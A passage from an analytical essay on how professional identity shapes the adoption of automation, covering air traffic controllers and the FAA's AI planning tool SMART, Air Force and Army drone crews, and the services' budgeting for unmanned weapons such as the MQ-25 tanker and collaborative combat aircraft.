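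Controllers know things that designers do not. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) explains that software engineers may not anticipate every situation, and that organisations usually expect operators to fill the gaps. Operators who do this every day learn where the gaps are. Much of that knowledge never reaches a written specification, because operators do not think to mention it until they see a machine get it wrong.

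The FAA has collected this knowledge largely through the union, which can choose representatives from many facilities and press reluctant managers to listen. The inspector general suggested resolving the STARS problems through formal agreements with the unions. But a union also bargains over its members' working conditions, so the same representatives could bring the FAA both a demand for more staff and a report of a false aircraft on the screen. Managers who expect the demand may discount the report.

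Some requests are hard to classify. In 2013 controllers objected that the FAA had relabelled some ERAM requirements as "enhancements" and postponed them. One was the ability to transfer a block of airspace from one controller to another as weather and traffic changed. Controllers insisted that some centres needed it, while the FAA was trying to finish within its budget. Both positions were plausible, but each also served the interests of the side that held it.

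Performance tests can settle some of these disputes. *Human Factors Lessons Learned* advises developers to use controllers who represent the whole workforce and never to substitute agreement among users for measured results. Tests can also reveal problems that nobody has complained about. An early version of a cockpit collision-warning system gave pilots instructions such as "Don't Climb". In simulations, pilots responded wrongly to these negative instructions half the time, for example by climbing, so the developers removed them. The engineers who built the fighters' ground-collision system had similarly turned pilots' complaints about false interventions into something they could measure.

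### AI in traffic planning

In June 2026 the FAA chose the company Air Space Intelligence to build a planning system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories). The contract is worth $875 million, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). SMART uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, predict congestion and recommend different routes or departure times before aircraft take off. It updates its recommendations during the day.

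The FAA says it wants to help controllers, not replace them. Its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated". NATCA's president, Nick Daniels, said in April that SMART was for planning ahead and that human controllers would keep responsibility for separation, according to the news aggregator Particle News. This is a divided settlement in Abbott's sense, in which software takes on more of the planning and controllers keep the work at the centre of their profession. That division may explain why the union's public response was mild.

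Some of the strongest objections came from outside the profession. In September, when the FAA was introducing the tool at Washington-area airports, the Virginia congressman Don Beyer called the project dangerously rushed and demanded that it stop (Common Dreams, 2026, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*). By 2 October, a conversation with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Other critics said SMART would not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

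The FAA's announcement of the contract, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), quotes the airlines' trade association and the head of Air Space Intelligence, but no controller. Neither the announcement nor the fact sheet describes how controllers took part in the design. They may still have done so, since press releases don't reliably record who took part in meetings.

As with STARS, the FAA is adapting a commercial product that other users have tested. Air Space Intelligence's software has been helping airline dispatchers, who plan flights for one company, and sceptics doubt that it will scale to the whole country. A planning error should be less dangerous than a window that hides an aircraft, because a controller can still act to prevent a collision. But SMART's recommendations will affect how many aircraft reach each controller and when, and controllers know from experience which combinations of traffic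 and weather are hard to handle in their airspace.

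## Who was allowed to fly military drones, and how their status shaped the work

Air traffic controllers had to persuade an employer that chose their equipment. Air Force pilots were in a stronger position, because pilots ran the Air Force. Scharre (2014) points out in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* that every officer who had held its top post up to 2014 was a pilot. So when the service took over its first modern drones in the 1990s, pilots could decide who would fly them and how. The US Army made different choices with nearly the same aircraft.

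### Two ways to fly almost the same aircraft

A drone, or remotely piloted aircraft, has no one aboard and is controlled or supervised by a crew elsewhere. General Atomics built both the Air Force's MQ-1 Predator and the Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle. Both are propeller aircraft that can watch an area for many hours and carry weapons. Scharre writes that a lay person could hardly tell them apart. The Air Force also bought the Reaper, a larger and faster aircraft that crews flew from the same kind of ground station as the Predator.

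| | Air Force Predator | Army Gray Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Who flew it | A rated officer, helped by a sensor operator | An enlisted operator |
| Controls | Joystick in a mock cockpit | Keyboard and mouse at a console |
| Takeoff and landing | By hand | Automatic |
| Where most crews worked | In the United States | In the war zone |

A Predator mission usually involved two crews. A small team at an airfield near the fighting flew the takeoff by hand over a local radio link, then passed the aircraft to a crew in Nevada, who flew the mission by satellite and handed it back for landing. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) describes this arrangement at Kandahar in Afghanistan. According to Whitmore's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2017), a command took about two seconds to travel from the ground cockpit to a distant aircraft and back. That delay was too long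 for a pilot to correct a bounce on the runway, so a nearby crew had to land the aircraft.

A Gray Eagle operator told the aircraft where to go, and its software worked the controls. An automatic system handled takeoff and landing, according to the U.S. Army's *Gray Eagle Armed Persistence*.

The Air Force reserved its drones for rated officers, who hold an aeronautical qualification such as pilot. According to *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020), a dissertation by an Air Force officer, the service's leaders argued that only a fully trained pilot could apply the rules for using weapons and fly in complicated airspace. In a paper for the Air Force's staff college, Rafnson wrote that the service's drone missions were riskier and more complicated than the Army's, and predicted that the Army would eventually need warrant officers for its hardest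 missions.

These arguments about who should command an armed aircraft do not show that the commander should also land it by hand, since a rated officer can supervise an automatic landing. But landing is one of the tasks pilots prize most, and drone crews tried to keep their work as much like flying as possible. Pilots wore flight suits on the ground, and a colonel who had flown both fighters and drones told Grant that crew members paid small fines if they called the ground station anything but a "cockpit".

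In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, said that the Air Force's insistence on qualified pilots was causing needless and expensive crashes. He contrasted its record with that of Army drones that landed automatically. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) noted that news outlets reported his figures differently and that his staff then corrected them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Pentagon spokesman clarified that human error had produced 36 per cent of Predator accidents and that many of those resulted from ground-station problems. The spokesman added that the Pentagon had no data for a comparison with the Army. Young expected automatic landing and other ground-station improvements to reduce Predator losses by only 25 per cent.

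### Accidents by phase of flight

The services classify accidents mainly by cost. For most of the period studied here, a Class A accident was one that killed someone or did more than $1 million in damage, and Class C began at $20,000 in damage.

*Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) reviewed all 30 Class A Predator accidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2006. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) studied 88 Predator and Reaper accidents from 2006 to 2011. It included less costly accidents, but investigators had found human error in all the accidents it covered.

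| Aircraft and fiscal years | Accidents | En route | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, 1997–2006 | 30, Class A, any cause | More than two-thirds | Most of the rest, counting final approach |
| Predator, 2006–2011 | 69, Classes A to C, human error | 37 (53.6%) | 24 (34.8%) |
| Reaper, 2006–2011 | 19, Classes A to C, human error | 2 (10.5%) | 13 (68.4%) |

A drone might spend most of a day en route and only a few minutes landing, so the percentages greatly understate how dangerous landing was per minute. In the typical Class A landing accident, the Predator bounced and damaged its landing gear and the ball that housed its sensors. Nullmeyer and colleagues found that pilots often continued a poor approach when they should have climbed away and tried again.

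The Army's record is harder to compare because C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) sorts accidents by cause rather than by phase of flight. It lists 54 Gray Eagle accidents from 2011 to 2017, including 35 in Class A. At least 11 of the Class A accidents involved engine problems. In seven the aircraft lost its control link, in four it did something nobody had commanded, in three it flew into a mountain and in two it ran out of fuel while circling. Automatic landing could not have prevented most of these.

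The Gray Eagle was not obviously safer overall. In 2016 and 2017 it had 27 accidents in about 154,000 flight hours. If the same share of those accidents were Class A as over the whole seven years, it had roughly 11 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours, about the same as the Predator's rate in 2004–2006. Major General Frank Tate, who directed Army aviation, said mechanical failures were especially troublesome in drones because nobody was aboard to take the stick and land gently.

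Counts of Class A accidents also depend on the price of the aircraft. The Army's small Shadow drone had 271 accidents in the same survey, but a Shadow costs so little that only one was Class A. The share of accidents due to human error is also uncertain. Nullmeyer and colleagues cite one study that attributed 16 per cent of Predator failures to human error and another that found human factors in 67 per cent of Predator accidents. The share depends heavily on whether an analyst treats a mistake at a badly designed console as a human error or an equipment problem.

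### Other explanations for the landing accidents

The Predator was an older design than the Gray Eagle, and the Air Force began using it almost straight after a demonstration programme. Equipment problems contributed to 13 of its first 15 Class A accidents. Its accident rate then fell from 23 per 100,000 hours in 1997–2003 to under 11 in 2004–2006, much as the F-16 fighter's had early in its service. In *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018) warn against comparing a new drone with a crewed aircraft that has already flown millions of hours.

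Landings made up an even larger share of human-error accidents for the newer Reaper than for the Predator. The old ground station that both aircraft used might explain this, but an old airframe cannot. Taranto found no clear difference between the kinds of human error in Predator and Reaper accidents, and concluded that safety standards should focus on the ground station. But with only 19 Reaper accidents, he could easily have missed a difference.

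The crews who landed Predators worked at the airfield and did not depend on the satellite link, so distance from the aircraft explains less than one might expect, though it probably mattered more en route. Landing crews still had to cope with some control delay and a narrow view from the aircraft's camera.

Strong crosswinds at Kandahar and Jalalabad also gave Predator pilots trouble, and they could not simply divert to a nearby runway that faced the wind, according to an officer quoted by Route Fifty. An automatic system would have had to land in the same wind.

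The pace of wartime expansion is a better-supported explanation for drone accidents. Predator crews flew fewer than 3,000 hours in 1997 and almost 60,000 in 2006. All the Class A landing accidents that Nullmeyer and colleagues reviewed happened in the last three years of that period, when the number of crews more than doubled. The first Predator pilots had usually completed two or three tours in another aircraft, but by 2006 the average was one. At least half of the new sensor operators came directly from basic training. The Army later had a similar experience with the Gray Eagle, whose accidents rose from two in 2011 to 15 in 2016 while the Army used the aircraft more.

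The Air Force had landed Predators by hand from the start, so hand landing alone cannot explain why the serious landing accidents came in a cluster. But hand landing made safe landings depend on experienced pilots when the Air Force was running short of them. Automatic landing would have reduced that dependence, so the Air Force probably lost some aircraft by choosing hand landing, though nobody has shown how many.

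Takeoff and landing, which the U.S. Air Force calls launch and recovery, remained hazardous. The Air Force's *Road to Wings* (2020), a training handbook on serious Reaper accidents since 2009, reports that most happened during combat operations or launch and recovery. In August 2023 a Reaper hit a runway at Kanoya Air Base in Japan, ran off it and was a complete loss, according to the Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*.

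### The Army's own resistance

The Army accepted automatic landing easily, but it resisted flying drones from the United States. For every Gray Eagle operator in a war zone, it needed roughly two more at home so that people could take turns deploying. A 2011 internal Army study confirmed that remote operation would be more efficient. As a compromise, Scharre proposed that soldiers keep deploying but also fly missions from home between deployments. The Army did not adopt the proposal, which Scharre attributes to soldiers' belief that going to war is what makes them soldiers.

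The Air Force embraced remote operation but did little to let one person control several aircraft. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed it to spend nearly $50 million on better technology to make this possible, but Scharre reports that it failed to comply. The Army, meanwhile, was preparing a ground station that would let one operator control two Gray Eagles.

This contrast is better evidence of culture than the accident figures. Each service held on to the part of the work that mattered most to its members, which for Air Force officers was flying and for soldiers was deploying. If the Air Force had simply been more conservative than the Army, it should have resisted remote operation too.

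The Air Force and the Army also had practical reasons. Early Air Force trials of multi-aircraft control had overloaded and frustrated crews. The Army feared that if it copied the Air Force's methods, the Pentagon might hand its drones to the Air Force, which had recently cut its own fleet. Scharre, a former Army infantryman who worked on drone policy at the Pentagon, criticises both services.

### Assignments and promotion

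The Air Force's rule that only rated officers could fly drones did not give drone pilots much prestige. Byrnes (2020), in *Synchronizing Change and Air Force Culture*, describes a widely shared ranking in which the best graduates of pilot training go to fighters, the next best to bombers, then others to transports and similar aircraft, and then "whatever after that", as one captain put it. Byrnes, an Air Force major, objects that studies by the service's School of Aerospace Medicine found no appreciable cognitive difference between drone pilots and other pilots.

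Most of the first drone pilots came from F-16 and F-15 fighters. As demand grew, the Air Force also assigned new graduates of pilot training to drones. Many had not volunteered. Michael Donley, Secretary of the Air Force from 2008 to 2013, told Grant that the service had assigned pilots, including fighter pilots, to drones against their wishes. It then had trouble keeping them because of stress, workload and low morale.

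Moving from drones to fighters was harder than the reverse. At one point the Air Force reported a shortage of 1,200 fighter pilots when it had gained almost as many drone pilots. Byrnes watched a colonel suggest to a general that the service retrain drone crews as fighter pilots. The general, who had just criticised the training system as too rigid, rejected the idea because it did not fit that system. He may have had good practical reasons, since flying a Reaper from the ground does not prepare a pilot for hard turns in a fighter, but he did not ask how much retraining the crews would need.

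Fighter pilots' low opinion of drones also came partly from working with them. Over Afghanistan and Iraq, they had to fly around zones reserved for drones, which delayed them on the way to urgent targets. Coordinating with a slow aircraft whose crew was hard to reach could delay them even longer. One of Grant's interviewees thought drones didn't earn credibility until about 2012. By then, drone crews had worked out better tactics and were doing some missions more effectively than anyone else.

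Drone pilots also had poor career prospects. Officers on the way to becoming generals usually hope to command a wing, a large Air Force unit. According to Lee, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, drone pilots had only one wing they could command, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force did not begin to choose additional bases until 2016. Gates complained in his memoirs that the Air Force made clear to pilots that flying a drone would help their careers less than flying a crewed aircraft.

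Robert Kinney and David Rayman, two officers writing in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, call the drone community's low promotion rates "well-documented". In 2015 Air Force leaders promised to raise those rates to match other officers'. The rates had increased by February 2019, according to the title of a Government Accountability Office report published that month.

Low status was only one possible cause of the low promotion rates. Grant describes crews so short-handed that they had to give up much of the career development open to other officers. An officer who spends years on combat shifts has less time for the schools and staff jobs that promotion boards tend to reward. Either prejudice on the boards or a shortage of crews could therefore explain the low rates. Each could also have made the other worse, because a career with poor prospects attracts fewer volunteers.

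### Staffing and burnout

In mid-2007 the Air Force kept eight Predator patrols in the air. Each patrol needed six crews, about 80 people in all. Gates pressed the service to reach 18 patrols within a year and later 60, counting other types of drone. War Room puts the growth between 2007 and 2015 at 800 per cent, faster than the service could supply aircraft or crews.

The Air Force kept up by having crews work longer and by using instructors on combat missions, which slowed the training of new pilots. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, said the service had enough officers willing to become drone pilots but too few instructors to train them. If he was right, opening the job to more people would not have helped until instructors could return to teaching.

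In 2015 the Air Force studied morale among Predator and Reaper crews. The From Balloons to Drones article *Flipping the Script* reports that continuous combat operations hurt morale more than anything else. Most Air Force units alternate between wartime duty and periods at home for rest and training. Drone crews, who fought from home, had no such break. The article recommends giving them the same cycle and argues that without it their squadrons underperform in combat.

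The main cause of burnout was therefore the workload, which came from commanders' demand for surveillance. But status may have affected how long the Air Force let the strain continue. Respondents to one Air Force study said the service's reluctance to help them improve their circumstances made them more likely to leave. The 2015 relief package offered larger bonuses and incentive pay, and brought in more reservists and contractors. The Air Force also won a temporary cut in combat patrols from 65 to 60, so that some crews could return to training others.

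### A separate career and the enlisted pilots

The Air Force had also created a separate career field for drone pilots, coded 18X. Its members are officers with a pilot's rating, but they train for drones from the start. The course Taranto describes took about a year. It included about 140 hours of classes and 48 hours in a simulator to qualify on instruments, then four weeks on the fundamentals of drone flying and a final course on the aircraft itself.

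A fighter pilot assigned to drones could hope to return to fighters, but an officer in the new 18X career field had prospects that depended on the drone force doing well. One colonel Grant interviewed thought this gave the force its first group of pilots with a lasting stake in its success. By 2019 most Reaper pilots entered through the 18X field, according to the commander of the main Reaper wing. One 18X officer had become a squadron commander, and the wing commander expected the first 18X colonel before long.

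The Air Force was slower to allow enlisted pilots. Congress repeatedly urged it to consider them, then ordered it to do so in the defence authorisation act for 2017. The Air Force responded by training enlisted pilots for only one drone, the Global Hawk, and expected to have 100 such pilots by 2020. The Global Hawk is an unarmed surveillance aircraft that crews direct by computer rather than with a stick. War Room points out that Global Hawk units already had more officer pilots than they needed, so the programme did not ease the shortage of Reaper crews.

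Starting enlisted people on an unarmed aircraft made sense if the Air Force's only concern was the use of weapons, but it also kept them away from the drone whose controls and missions were most like a fighter's. The Army's experience suggests that enlisted people can operate an armed drone, but it doesn't show that they could fly the Air Force's missions, which Rafnson says are harder.

### The Distinguished Warfare Medal

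Some of the strongest opposition to rewarding drone crews came from outside the Air Force. Donley told Grant that two attempts to create awards for them failed because the Army and Pentagon leaders objected. They did not want drone pilots to receive medals similar to those for people risking their lives in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In February 2013 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for exceptional contributions to combat by people who were not physically present, including drone and cyber operators. It ranked above the Bronze Star, which soldiers can earn for bravery under fire. Veterans' groups and members of Congress protested, and Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the medal two months later. He replaced it with a small device that recipients would attach to an existing medal.

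Critics objected mainly to the medal's rank, and a person can believe that physical danger deserves a higher honour without thinking poorly of drone crews. A drone pilot's decision can save soldiers' lives or kill the wrong people, but the pilot is not in danger while making it. Military awards have long given great weight to danger, so drone crews received less recognition than the effects of their work might have justified.

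### Did Air Force leaders resist drones?

Gates thought the Air Force had little enthusiasm for drones. He recalled that in 1992, when he ran the Central Intelligence Agency, the Air Force turned down his offer to develop them jointly because, he was told, people joined the Air Force to fly. The service did not appear much more interested a decade later. It requested money for seven Predators for 2003, and Congress paid for 29.

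The generals who did most to bring the Predator into the Air Force were fighter pilots. Ronald Fogleman, the service's chief from 1994 to 1997, thought the Army was using the aircraft badly and saw that it could fill a gap in battlefield reconnaissance. He set up the first Predator squadron in 1995, before the defence secretary gave the Air Force control of the programme in April 1996. John Jumper, another fighter pilot, pushed to arm the Predator with Hellfire missiles. It first fired one in a test in January 2001 and in combat that October. The Mitchell Institute (2022) credits much of the programme's success to such supporters and to Big Safari, an Air Force office that specialises in buying equipment quickly.

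Their subordinates did not always agree. War Room repeats an account of a briefing at which officers on Air Combat Command's staff, most of them fighter, bomber and spy-plane pilots, laughed and snorted at a description of the Predator's speed and range.

Grant compared ten Air Force and Navy drone programmes to find out why the services adopted only some of them. He concluded that adoption depended mainly on whether a drone solved a pressing military problem and had steady funding. He found that culture strengthened or weakened adoption, and that in the Air Force it affected how quickly and how well drones were adopted more than whether they were adopted. Grant was a rated officer for 20 years and relied partly on interviews with generals about their own decisions, so he may be too kind to them. Gates may be too harsh on the Air Force, because he was trying to win two wars and judged it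 by what it contributed to them. Its leaders also had to prepare for enemies with air defences that a Predator could not survive.

Lee gives culture a larger role, arguing in a 2019 article on the Predator that competing norms within the Air Force explain why it developed and used the aircraft so unevenly. The service prizes both flying and new technology that makes it more effective in war, and the Predator appealed to the second value but conflicted with the first. This account explains how the same organisation could fight to acquire the Predator, arm it within a few years and still treat its crews as second-rate, which simple resistance cannot explain.

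The two studies disagree more about the aircraft than about the drone crews. Grant's explanation works well for purchases, since the Air Force ended up with 174 Predators and, by the end of 2015, 165 Reapers. It works less well for staffing, because the Air Force took years to give drone pilots a career of their own, even though the wars created an obvious need for them and Congress was willing to pay. This shortage of crews suggests that the Air Force's adoption of drones was distorted, although the number of aircraft alone would suggest full adoption.

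According to Byrnes, Reaper crews formed the Air Force's largest tactical flying community by 2020. In 2025 the Air Force still had a separate officer career for drone pilots and allowed only officers to fly the Reaper. How long that career lasts will depend on which aircraft its pilots have to fly. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, and in 2020 Byrnes wrote that it was trying to cut remotely flown aircraft from its budget while expanding its fighter force.

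## How the identities of armed services shape which unmanned weapons are bought

Each American service draws up its own budget request, which the defence secretary's office and Congress can change. Most of the officers who prepare these requests made their careers in crewed aircraft, ships or ground units. The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that this background has shaped America's unmanned weapons more than money or technical progress has.

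### From identity to budget

A service tends to promote officers who do well in its most prestigious specialty. Years later, some of them run the offices that decide what a new weapon must do and which programmes to fund first. They have seen fighters or submarines perform, but have to guess how an untried machine would perform. When money is short, programmes that help their specialty have well-placed defenders, and those that compete with it or belong to no specialty are easy to cut, even if everyone acts in good faith.

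In the Hoover Institution podcast episode *How We Learned to Love Unmanned*, Thomas Mahnken, who studies military innovation, says that bomber pilots held the post of Air Force chief of staff until 1974 and fighter pilots have held it since, with one or two exceptions. That shift did happen, but the first career fighter pilot took over in 1982.

Schneider (2023), in *Investing in Emerging Technologies*, found that the services favour crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles, followed by unmanned munitions and support equipment such as missiles and communications, with unmanned vehicles last. Programmes that Congress forces several services to share rarely last, because no service wants them enough to protect them for years.

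After the Second World War, the Air Force called missiles "pilotless aircraft" to keep the Army from getting control of them. It first favoured cruise missiles, which fly much like aeroplanes. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, then worried that a weapon so like a bomber could replace one, and the Air Force turned to ballistic missiles. It argued that these were too inaccurate to replace bombers. Early guidance was crude, but the Air Force helped keep it crude by spending little on improving it. Civilian officials eventually set up a protected office inside the service to develop ballistic missiles.

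In the Navy, the main competition is between aviators, submariners and surface officers. The Navy had little enthusiasm for ballistic missiles until Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the development of nuclear-powered submarines, saw that the missiles would give his submarines a mission.

### The argument of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*

Schneider and Macdonald's book *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025) counts mines, torpedoes, missiles and satellites as unmanned, along with drones. According to the Hoover Institution, where Schneider works, the book examines why remotely controlled aircraft dominate the American arsenal when munitions dominated it earlier. Schneider and Macdonald used interviews with senior decision-makers, military doctrine and historical records covering more than a century, according to the New Books Network's *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare*.

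The first episode of the Hoover Institution's podcast *America's quest for Autonomous War* rejects two simpler explanations for which unmanned weapons the United States buys. Technical progress made drones possible, but it does not explain why the country did so little with mines, or why a service run by pilots led the way in drones. Money does not explain these choices either, because people have to decide what to buy before they can spend it.

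Their own explanation combines four factors. At the book's launch at the Hoover Institution in March 2025, Schneider called service identity the "number one reason" for buying some weapons over others. But identity gives little guidance about unfamiliar technology, so beliefs about war also matter, such as the belief that new technology periodically transforms warfare and rewards whoever adopts it first. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment, spread this idea by teaching it to officers and scholars who later gained influence.

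The other belief is that Americans will not support a war that costs many American lives. Officers who had served in Vietnam passed it on, and Schneider learned it as a new Air Force officer in 2005. She later learned that researchers had revised it, finding that Americans tolerate casualties better when they believe in a war and expect to win. The original belief still encouraged the Pentagon to buy weapons that kept its own people out of danger.

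Beliefs affect budgets when influential people, whom Schneider and Macdonald call policy entrepreneurs, promote them. General John Jumper, the fighter pilot who pushed to arm the Predator, had been closely involved when a fighter was shot down over Bosnia and its pilot needed a complicated rescue. Schneider says the experience made Jumper think seriously about unmanned aircraft.

The last factor is a critical juncture, a war or crisis that makes a service reconsider what it had neglected. James Roche, the Air Force secretary in 2001, recalled strong resistance to arming the Predator until "two buildings fell over". General Atomics had developed the aircraft largely without a Pentagon request, and Schneider thinks the company's gamble would probably have failed without the September 11 attacks.

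### What reviewers accept and dispute

Reviewers of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* generally accept that the services' cultures affected what they bought, but disagree with the book and with one another about how much it proves. Rhodes, in a review for the Australian Army's research centre, agrees that culture was a bigger barrier to unmanned weapons than arguments about their capability, but wants more on what commanders needed. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could watch a place for longer than crewed aircraft could. Grant's comparison of ten drone programmes, described earlier, also found that a pressing military problem mattered most.

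Hutto, who also reviewed *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, praises the history but finds the causal argument ambiguous. The book gives individual champions a leading role, but in its account they succeed only when a war or crisis suits the weapon they favour. Wars and crises may therefore explain more about which weapons are adopted than the champions do.

Coventry (2026), reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, finds its account of the two beliefs persuasive. He objects mainly that the book almost ignores the CIA, which helped pioneer the Predator. The agency would have been a useful comparison because it is not an armed service and has no corps of fighter pilots to protect.

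The theory is also hard to disprove because it uses the Air Force's identity to explain both reluctance to adopt unmanned weapons and eagerness for them. Pilots love flying, so they should resist drones, but the service is also insecure about its independence, so it should take over any mission a rival might claim. Schneider's 2023 chapter makes the theory more testable by specifying that the Air Force accepts technology it dislikes when another service competes for it.

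### How a strike drone became a tanker

No other service competed with the Navy for its carrier drone, so the programme is a useful test of what a service does when it can follow its own preferences. The technology had also made a strong start. Under a 2007 contract worth $635.8 million, Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs, tailless drones the size of a fighter, to find out whether they could operate from a carrier. In July 2013, one of them landed on the USS *George H.W. Bush* without a pilot steering it.

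Keith Button reports in Aerospace America that the X-47B caught the third of the four arresting wires, the one Navy pilots aim for, in all seven of its carrier landings that year. In 2015 it also refueled in flight from a tanker. The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on the demonstration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015).

While engineers were proving that the aircraft could land, officials kept changing what its successor would do.

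| Year | Programme | Intended job | Defences it should face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | N-UCAV | Reconnaissance | Protected airspace |
| 2003 | J-UCAS, shared with the Air Force | Reconnaissance, strike, electronic attack, attacks on air defences | Those deep inside enemy territory |
| 2006 | N-UCAS | Reconnaissance, strike, attacks on air defences | Heavy |
| 2011 | UCLASS | Surveillance and strike | Heavy |
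| 2013 | UCLASS, revised | Surveillance and counter-terrorism, with light strike | Few or none |
| 2016 | MQ-25 | Refuelling other aircraft, with some surveillance | No initial stealth requirement |

The Pentagon's requirements council cut the requirements for the Navy's unmanned carrier-based aircraft most sharply in December 2012, when it told the Navy to put affordability first. It set a $150 million limit on the cost of the aircraft needed to keep one patrol going 600 nautical miles from the carrier. Senator John McCain and other members of Congress wanted a more heavily armed aircraft that could survive strong defences. The argument over whether to prioritise surveillance or strike delayed the main contract by about three years, according to GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016).

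Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, ended the dispute in late 2015. He told Jan Tegler of Aerospace America that some officials wanted an expensive stealthy strike drone, while the Obama White House wanted a long-endurance aircraft to pursue terrorists. The Navy wanted a drone that would watch the area around the carrier but not operate alongside the carrier's crewed aircraft.

Work asked officials what the carriers needed most, and they agreed it was stealth. He asked whether a stealthy drone could arrive sooner than extra F-35Cs, the Navy's new stealth fighters. They said it could not, so he sped up purchases of the fighter and chose a cheaper drone to refuel it.

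#### Cost, range and identity

Work's account is good evidence that cost mattered, because he was not a pilot protecting crewed aircraft. He had been a Marine artillery officer and had co-written a 2007 report in favour of unmanned combat aircraft. The Navy's chief at the time, Admiral John Richardson, was a submariner rather than a pilot.

The savings are harder to measure. GAO reported that the Navy had planned to spend over $3 billion on the surveillance and strike drone through fiscal year 2022, and later planned to spend more than $2 billion on the tanker from 2017 to 2021. These sums cover different years, so the tanker was not necessarily $1 billion cheaper.

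The Navy also had technical reasons for caution. A Pentagon official told Button that the X-47B was a test aircraft with ageing flight systems, and that strike missions would need big advances in autonomy. Landing on a ship is difficult, but the ship's crew help the aircraft land, whereas an enemy would try to stop a strike. The U.S. Naval Institute blog post *we won't be launching sharks with lasers on their foreheads* (2016) presents the tanker decision as a sensible lesson from earlier programmes that had attempted too much at once.

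The critics' best argument was that carrier fighters had too little range. China's DF-21D anti-ship missile can reach about 1,850 km. An F-35C has a combat radius, the distance it can fly to a target and still return, of about 1,110 km. If the carrier stayed beyond the missile's reach, an F-35C would need 740 km more radius to attack the launcher, and a Super Hornet would need 920 km more.

The X-47B's published range of 3,890 km covers the flight out and back, so its radius is at most 1,945 km, barely enough for the same attack. Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain, estimated that a purpose-built successor could have a radius of more than 2,780 km. Tankers can help the existing fighters reach farther, but a pilot still has to fly into the defences.

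Identity probably influenced the choice before it reached Work. His comparison assumed that the Navy would keep buying the F-35C. When critics suggested cancelling the fighter to pay for a stealthy drone, he replied that the F-35C was the fastest way to get stealth onto a carrier. By 2015 he was right, because the fighter already existed while the drone's purpose was still in dispute. That difference resulted from years of steady support for the crewed fighter and shifting plans for the drone.

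The tanker also fits Schneider's order of preference, since it helps crewed fighters without competing with them. But it met a real need too, because Super Hornets were using flights to refuel one another. Cost and the dispute over requirements are enough to explain why the Navy abandoned a stealthy drone in 2016, but identity better explains why the F-35C was never seriously at risk. *Innovation from the Sea* (2019), a study of naval drones, goes further and calls the Navy the biggest obstacle to using them.

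In 2016 the Navy hoped to have the tanker on carriers in 2023 or 2024, but the first operational MQ-25 did not fly until 25 April 2026, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *Boeing Awarded LRIP Contract for MQ-25 Stingray*. In September the Navy awarded Boeing $562 million for the first three production aircraft and parts for three more, with deliveries from 2029, according to Seapower's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). The Navy plans a fleet of 76, including test aircraft.

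A stealthy strike drone would probably have taken even longer. But Gary Roughead, a former Navy chief, had warned that choosing a tanker would delay a strike drone further. He sat on the board of Northrop Grumman, which had built the X-47B, so he was not a neutral critic. By November 2026 the programme was preparing for the MQ-25's first trip to a carrier and considering wider roles for the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* (2026).

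### Drone wingmen and the pilot's place

The Air Force's main drone project also supports crewed fighters, but its drones would fight beside them. These drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are jets that largely fly themselves while a pilot in a nearby fighter gives them tasks, such as attacking an aircraft or a ground target. In 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first versions, and both designs flew in 2025.

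Unlike a Reaper pilot, the pilot in this concept sits in a cockpit close to the fighting and commands several aircraft. Fighter pilots, the Air Force's most prestigious specialty, keep control of the weapons. In Abbott's terms, the drones have a subordinate place in the fighter pilot's jurisdiction. Schneider expected the Air Force to favour this arrangement, and noted that fighter pilots already spend much of their effort managing radars and other sensors.

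There is also a practical reason to have fighter pilots direct drones. A strong enemy could jam the satellite links that Reaper crews rely on, while a pilot flying nearby can use a shorter link that is harder to disrupt. But the pilot would have to direct the drones while flying a fighter and trying to survive, and in earlier Air Force trials, controlling several drones at once overloaded even crews on the ground. Trials could compare fighter pilots with controllers in a larger aircraft farther back. If the controllers did better and the Air Force still insisted on fighter pilots, identity would be the more likely reason.

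Schneider argues that fighter pilots prefer drones that imitate fighters, which makes the aircraft expensive and leaves less money for long-range missiles and cheap drones.

### Small drones and pressure from outside

The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have shown how useful large numbers of cheap drones can be. In the United States, much of the pressure to buy them has come from civilian leaders. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme meant to field several thousand inexpensive autonomous systems within two years. By most accounts it had delivered hundreds when the two years ended.

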